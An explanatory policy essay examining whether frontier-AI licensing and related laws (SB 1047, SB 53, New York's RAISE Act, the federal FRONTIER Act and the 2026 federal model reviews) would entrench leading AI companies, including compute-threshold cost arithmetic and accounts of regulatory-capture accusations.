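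Later in October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture through lobbying. Ng told *The Australian Financial Review* that requiring licences for AI was a "massively, colossally dumb idea", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). In his Senate statement, he also criticised non-profits, which he said had a financial incentive to create "phantoms". His complaint was about the sector in general, though it could apply to groups with Open Philanthropy grants.

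Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, from the same month, was milder than any of these. It warned that rushing into "the wrong kind of regulation" could concentrate power and hurt competition, but did not mention licensing, the fellows or Open Philanthropy. Its more than 1,800 signatories included Raji, LeCun, Ng and Narayanan, who disagreed on many other issues, including whether Open Philanthropy was part of the problem.

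At a Senate hearing in July 2024, JD Vance, then a Republican senator from Ohio, said that the chief executives who warned most loudly about AI's dangers often led companies that were already ahead. He worried that a law they pushed for would benefit them more than consumers. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who chaired the House task force on AI, preferred to let existing regulators handle AI in their own fields instead of creating a new bureaucracy with a universal licensing requirement.

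### Motives on both sides

Jack Clark, an executive at Anthropic, opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". This was essentially the critics' objection, though Anthropic was one of the companies that stood to win. Clark's opposition doesn't prove that Anthropic would have gained nothing from licensing, but it counts against the idea of a joint plan between the funder, OpenAI and Anthropic, since one would expect both companies to have wanted licensing if its purpose was to help them.

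Some of Open Philanthropy's grantees also supported rules that leading companies fought. The Center for AI Safety, which had received $5.2 million from the funder, helped to promote California's SB 1047 through its political arm. The bill imposed safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it, according to the forum post *Mozilla encourages Gavin Newsom to veto popular AI regulation bill* (2024). Mozilla, a leading defender of open-source software, also opposed it, and so took the same side as the companies that such a rule was supposed to protect. The Center's support for the bill shows that a group funded by Open Philanthropy was willing to burden OpenAI. But SB 1047 did not require licences, so the companies' opposition is weak evidence of how they would have received a licensing law.

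*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, but it also says the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. According to the paper, large technology firms have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. It presents as a greater risk that professions threatened by AI, such as teachers, doctors and lawyers, would try to bend a new regulator to their own ends.

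Many of the critics also had commercial interests. Meta, LeCun's employer, released open-weight models and would have suffered from limits on them. Other signatories of the Mozilla statement worked for Mistral, a French company that releases open-weight models, for Hugging Face, which hosts such models, and for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture, citing statements by LeCun and the investor Marc Andreessen among their examples. Raji and Narayanan, who are academics, had no such obvious stake and reached much the same conclusion. The critics' commercial interests are a reason to check their argument carefully, but they do not change the arithmetic of fixed costs.

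The sincerity of licensing's supporters doesn't settle whether it would protect the leading companies. A think-tank leader told Wei and colleagues that when companies genuinely support regulation, others with more selfish aims can co-opt their position. The same could happen to a philanthropist who wants licensing purely to prevent a catastrophe.

The most important reply to the incumbent-protection argument is that licensing may be justified even though it would help incumbents. A government can inspect a handful of licensed developers more easily than hundreds of unlicensed ones, and the public might reasonably accept less competition in return for a lower risk of disaster. Under the definition that Wei and colleagues use, a rule counts as regulatory capture only if industry influence produced it and it harms the public interest. Whether licensing harms the public interest depends on how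 large the catastrophic risk is and how much a licence would reduce it. Critics such as Venkatasubramanian, who called the feared catastrophes "speculative science fiction", see a real loss of competition and almost no benefit, while people who think the danger is serious can consider the same loss well worth accepting.

### What policy experts feared

Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 to find out what regulatory capture might look like in the United States. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, think-tank researchers, grantmakers and a few Europeans. The team did not approach anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose AI models.

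Most of the experts feared industry would secure weak rules or none at all. Only three of the 17 interviews included discussion of companies using AI policy to affect competition, and in two of those the expert played down the danger. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many were concerned about how much influence the companies had. When asked how companies exert that influence, experts mentioned agenda-setting in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13 and the capture of academic research in 10.

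The former congressional staffer said that, in their experience, giving congressional offices more technical expertise sometimes makes them less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. If that is generally true, AI fellows may have made strict licensing less likely, whatever their funder hoped.

The study is useful because the interviewees could see lobbying that the public could not, but 17 interviews cannot establish how common a practice is. Wei was also a fellow at RAND, so some readers may discount the findings. But larger, more recent work also suggests that companies mostly want lighter rules. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms, and the most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation.

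One reassuring answer from the interviews is now outdated. An executive at a US think tank said that AI companies were not trying to use regulation to keep out competitors because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a much stronger market position to defend.

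### The accusation in 2026

In July 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI czar until March, said that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". The dispute was over Chinese open-weight models, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). Sacks argued that labelling them as products of intellectual property theft would scare American developers away from models they could legally download and improve. He cited two American companies, Thinking Machines and Cursor, that had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

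At about the same time, the chipmaker Nvidia organised an open letter defending open-weight models. *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Google signed it late and Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic said it did not want a ban, but it had never released an open-weight model, so it had less to lose from restrictions than most of the signatories.

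The accusation intensified in September, when Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI systems were now speeding up AI development and that safety work needed time to keep up. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. He said Anthropic would do so immediately and asked governments to require it of the other companies. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had previously brought accusations of regulatory capture.

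Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei also wanted a waiver from American antitrust law so that the companies could coordinate. Sacks replied that they were free to slow down whenever they liked. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him telling them to stop asking for antitrust law to be suspended "so you can form a cartel". He also rejected an approval process that would replace product liability.

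Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, so the companies would take a legal risk if they followed Sacks's advice to agree among themselves. Still, he had identified a different way for incumbents to gain. Licensing imposes costs on newcomers that the leaders can easily afford, while an agreement on pace would mean the leaders stop trying to overtake one another. Outsiders could use the pause to catch up, unless governments imposed the same limits on them. Amodei wrote that coordination would let frontier developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Preserving that advantage may be the only way to get competing companies to slow down, but a critic of cartels would also expect the companies to want it.

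Other critics thought Amodei's plan left too much to the industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei was sincere but called the plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". He thought Amodei wanted the government to make everyone do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already did. The former congressional staffer had raised the same worry about codifying incumbents' practices in 2024. Karpf also expected evaluators with desks at Anthropic to end up applying for jobs there, and he compared this with Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron. Unlike Sacks, who wanted companies to face liability and market pressure, Karpf wanted government enforcement. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also supported regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*,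 called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic and a co-founder of the data company Palantir, said that the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI were promoting could create an oligopoly with too much power over public policy, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). He also praised Anthropic's performance and said he was proud to back it. His warning is harder to dismiss as self-interest because his stake in Anthropic would probably gain from such an oligopoly, although he has other technology investments that might lose from it.

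## Whether thresholds spare small developers

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy disputed the charge that licensing would protect the leading companies. He said that rules for frontier models would create "unique hurdles and costs" for companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He argued that start-ups and independent researchers build less dangerous systems, so the rules would spare them and even give them an advantage.

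Levine and his critics were partly talking about different things. He was describing small firms as they are now, most of which train nothing near the frontier. Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian were more worried about who could join the leaders, which depends on whether a growing firm can afford to comply once its models are large enough to be covered. A law that exempted all start-ups could therefore still make it harder for them to grow into rivals of companies like OpenAI.

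### What it costs to reach the threshold

Most of the laws and bills discussed since 2023 set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations. A common approximation for the computation that goes into training a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. About two of the six operations run the model on the text, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about a sixteenth of the threshold.

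If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. That is roughly 32,000 chips running for three months. At the same rates, the 70-billion-parameter model would cost less than $9 million. These figures leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, so the real cost of getting to the frontier is much higher. Levine was right on the narrow question of who is exempt today, because no university lab or ordinary start-up would reach 10^26 operations by accident.

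A fixed threshold gets cheaper to cross as the price of computation falls. If the price halves to $1 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations cost $69 million, and at 50 cents they cost $35 million. More firms could then afford to train a model above the threshold without any change in the law. Legislators can prevent this by adding a test in dollars. If a rule covers only models that take more than 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million, then at $1 per chip-hour a developer could use 1.44 × 10^26 operations before the rule applied, and at 50 cents it could use 2.88 × 10^26.

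There is no official count of the models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Leading developers rarely disclose their training compute, so outside counts rely on estimates. New York will publish a list of the large developers that file with it, but only after its law takes effect in January 2027.

### Whom the laws cover

None of the main measures since Politico's article would have made developers obtain a license before training or releasing a model. They differ mostly in which developers they cover and how much those developers have to do.

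| Measure | Developers or models covered | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | Above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million; also some expensive fine-tuning | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, annual audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Vetoed in 2024 |
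| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | All: short public report, incident reports within 15 days. Large: published safety framework and risk assessments | Enacted in September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Much the same, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement | In effect from January 2027 |
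| Federal FRONTIER Act | Above 10^26 operations, with two higher tiers based on revenue and AI spending | Public and incident reports; then framework, audit and registration; then outside verification | Introduced in July 2026 |

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) had no cost or revenue test, and its lower threshold for biological models counts against Levine's answer. At the prices assumed above, reaching that threshold of 10^23 operations would cost about $139,000, which a small company or a university lab could pay. The order only required reports, so the burden would have been modest. Still, the threshold shows that people worried about biological weapons may want rules that cover developers much smaller than the leading companies.

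SB 1047 took the figure of 10^26 from Biden's order, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted, and added the $100 million test. Its supporters gave much the same answer as Levine. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* said that the "vast majority of AI startups" would have little or no new duties. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the bill would not apply to developers below its dollar thresholds, except for its rules for operators of very large computing clusters and some whistleblower protections, and that only another law could change this.

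The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) confirms what they say about the dollar figures. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the $100 million figure would have changed only with inflation. The bill's duties were heavier than those of any later state law in the table, because it barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. However, developers would have judged that risk themselves and would not have needed an official's permission. They also would have needed to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, so SB 1047 did not contain the condition that would make open release impossible under some licensing schemes.

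California's next attempt was much lighter. *California SB 53* (2025) states that it aims to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations but has no more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them, and report critical safety incidents. It must also avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A company can meet most of these requirements with a web page and someone to handle incidents. Revenue includes that of affiliates under common control, so a large company cannot avoid the fuller duties by training its models in a small subsidiary.

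According to JD Supra, New York's original RAISE Act counted a company as a large developer if it had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computation for such models. The 2026 amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

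The change matters for well-funded start-ups. A company might have raised $3 billion, spent $1.5 billion of it on AI over three years, and earn $20 million a year. If it had spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models, New York's original test would have made it a large developer, but the revenue test makes it a small one, with lighter duties. That helps newcomers, but it also lets a company with low revenue train one of the world's most powerful models without publishing a safety framework.

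New York kept one provision that looks a little like a license. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers details such as ownership and contact information, and the regulator has no power under the act to refuse it because a model is unsafe, so this is a registration requirement. The act requires the regulator to divide its costs pro rata among large developers but does not specify the basis for the shares. Shares based on the number of frontier models would weigh more on a company just above $500 million in revenue than on one with $50 billion and as many models, while shares based on revenue would not. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier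 AI Models* (2026) lists a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file, which is trivial for a large developer. Universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research.

### The federal bills and the growing firm

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals more directly with firms growing towards the frontier. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a transparency report and report serious incidents. A developer would count as "large" if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers would also need a safety framework, an annual independent audit and a place on a federal register. The heaviest duties would fall on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, which would have to give a licensed verification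 organisation continuing access to their records. The bill would license these auditors rather than the developers.

The imaginary start-up would be a large developer under this bill, since it took in $60 million and spent $1.5 billion on AI over three years. If compliance cost $5 million a year, like the license in the earlier example, that would be a quarter of its annual revenue but only 1% of the $500 million it spends on AI in an average year. So a firm big enough to face these duties could usually afford them, and the tiers add duties in smaller steps than the single jump a compute threshold alone would create.

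A suspension would be harder to absorb. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict any frontier developer's model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing and go to court. These protections would help, but a start-up with one product could lose all its customers during a suspension that a company with several products would survive. The power has no revenue test, and adding one would be odd because a developer's revenue doesn't affect how dangerous its model is.

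Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, defended it in nearly the same terms as Levine. He said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that it focuses on only "the handful of companies" at the frontier. The bill would also block state rules on the same subjects, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. One national set of duties would save small frontier developers some legal work, although they already have few duties under those state laws.

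Congress has not enacted any of this. The FRONTIER Act came out of a broader package, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its two main sponsors had proposed a draft in June that would override state laws for three years, and a safety group thought that draft did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). The FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

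Senate negotiators went further than the House. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. That power could work much like a license if companies felt they had to get clearance before releasing a model. The talks had stalled by the end of September, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not introduce a bill before the election.

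### Dangerous models below the line

Levine's answer also holds only if developers below the threshold are building less dangerous systems. Training compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do.

One reason is that training gets cheaper as developers find methods that reach a given level of capability with less computation. Kapoor and Narayanan put the fall in cost for image classifiers at 44-fold over seven years. If language models improved as much, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model with about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, or roughly $3 million at the prices above. Nobody has shown that they will, but Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Unbundling AI Openness*, note that open models from Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek already rival leading Western systems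 at much lower cost.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further, creates a different gap. In the Center for a New American Security's annotated copy of Biden's order (CNAS, 2023), Paul Scharre, who supports licensing, pointed out that people can often modify a finished model for a few hundred dollars. The same method can remove a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. SB 1047 covered a fine-tuned model as a new model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. SB 53 counts fine-tuning towards a model's total computation, but a "frontier developer" must itself use, or intend to use, enough computation to meet the threshold. Someone who spends $300 removing the safeguards from another company's model therefore appears to fall outside SB 53.

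To close a related gap, the original RAISE Act covered models made by distillation if the computation cost more than $5 million. In distillation, a developer uses a large model's outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The final version has no such clause.

In SB 53, legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future, and told a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. That would protect small developers from a regulator that wanted to extend the rules to them, but if a cheap model turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to apply the same duties to it.

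A high threshold leaves small developers free, but more of the dangerous models will fall below it as training gets cheaper. Lowering the threshold would cover more of those models, but it would also burden the start-ups Levine said the rules would spare, which is a problem for his position. Supporters can regulate dangerous models and spare small developers only while dangerous capabilities remain expensive.

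### The government's review of models in 2026

In 2026 the federal government began to intervene in the release of particular models, without a licensing law. The intervention followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had exceptional abilities in hacking and cybersecurity. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary review and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and Anthropic had to disable both for all users.

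The government lifted the controls on Mythos after two weeks and on Fable a few days later. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Sam Altman, who had asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, called this "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, after a 12-day delay.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that these steps amounted to licensing because OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also called the system "de facto licensing". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, agreed and described the rules as opaque and apparently improvised. If this was licensing, it was closer than any of the state laws to what Levine and his critics had argued about.

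At first the burden fell where Levine had predicted. The government held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave their competitors a little time. Kahn found that more American businesses were talking about open-source models because they no longer wanted to rely on a product the government could switch off. The most capable open-source models came from Chinese companies, so some of the benefit may have gone to foreign rivals instead of American start-ups.

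The framework that followed in August was more ambiguous. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies agreed to it at a White House meeting, but the administration did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes it from reports and people familiar with it. A developer can submit a closed model for up to 30 days of government review before release. The framework reportedly covers models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but one of Nolan's sources said it did not clearly define either condition. Even the developer's own employees would reportedly have limited access to the model during the review, so the company could lose internal use of it as well as sales.

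A test based on capabilities avoids some of the problems with compute thresholds, since it could cover a dangerous model that was cheap to train. But a small developer that can calculate how many operations it will use still can't predict whether officials will consider its next model state-of-the-art under criteria it has never seen. The June order allowed the government to classify the testing process, though the large companies at the meeting at least knew what they had agreed to.

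Open-weight models were apparently exempt. Some people thought this would help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles, almost exactly as Levine had predicted. Smaller and open-source laboratories feared that customers would prefer closed models with the government's approval, so the exemption would hurt the firms it was supposed to help. This is plausible for banks, hospitals and government contractors, which often want official assurance before they buy. But Nolan reported no lost sales, only the fear of them, and the customers Kahn described in July were moving away from closed models. It is too early to know which effect is larger.

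The Center for American Progress warned that a president with secret criteria could delay one company's model and approve a competitor's for political reasons, a danger that neither Levine nor his critics had emphasised in 2023. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Department of Defense when Commerce imposed the controls. The Center allowed that the controls may have been justified on security grounds, but outsiders had no good way to check because the criteria were secret. In such a system, an incumbent's relationship with the White House may protect it more than its size does, and a start-up would probably have neither advantage.
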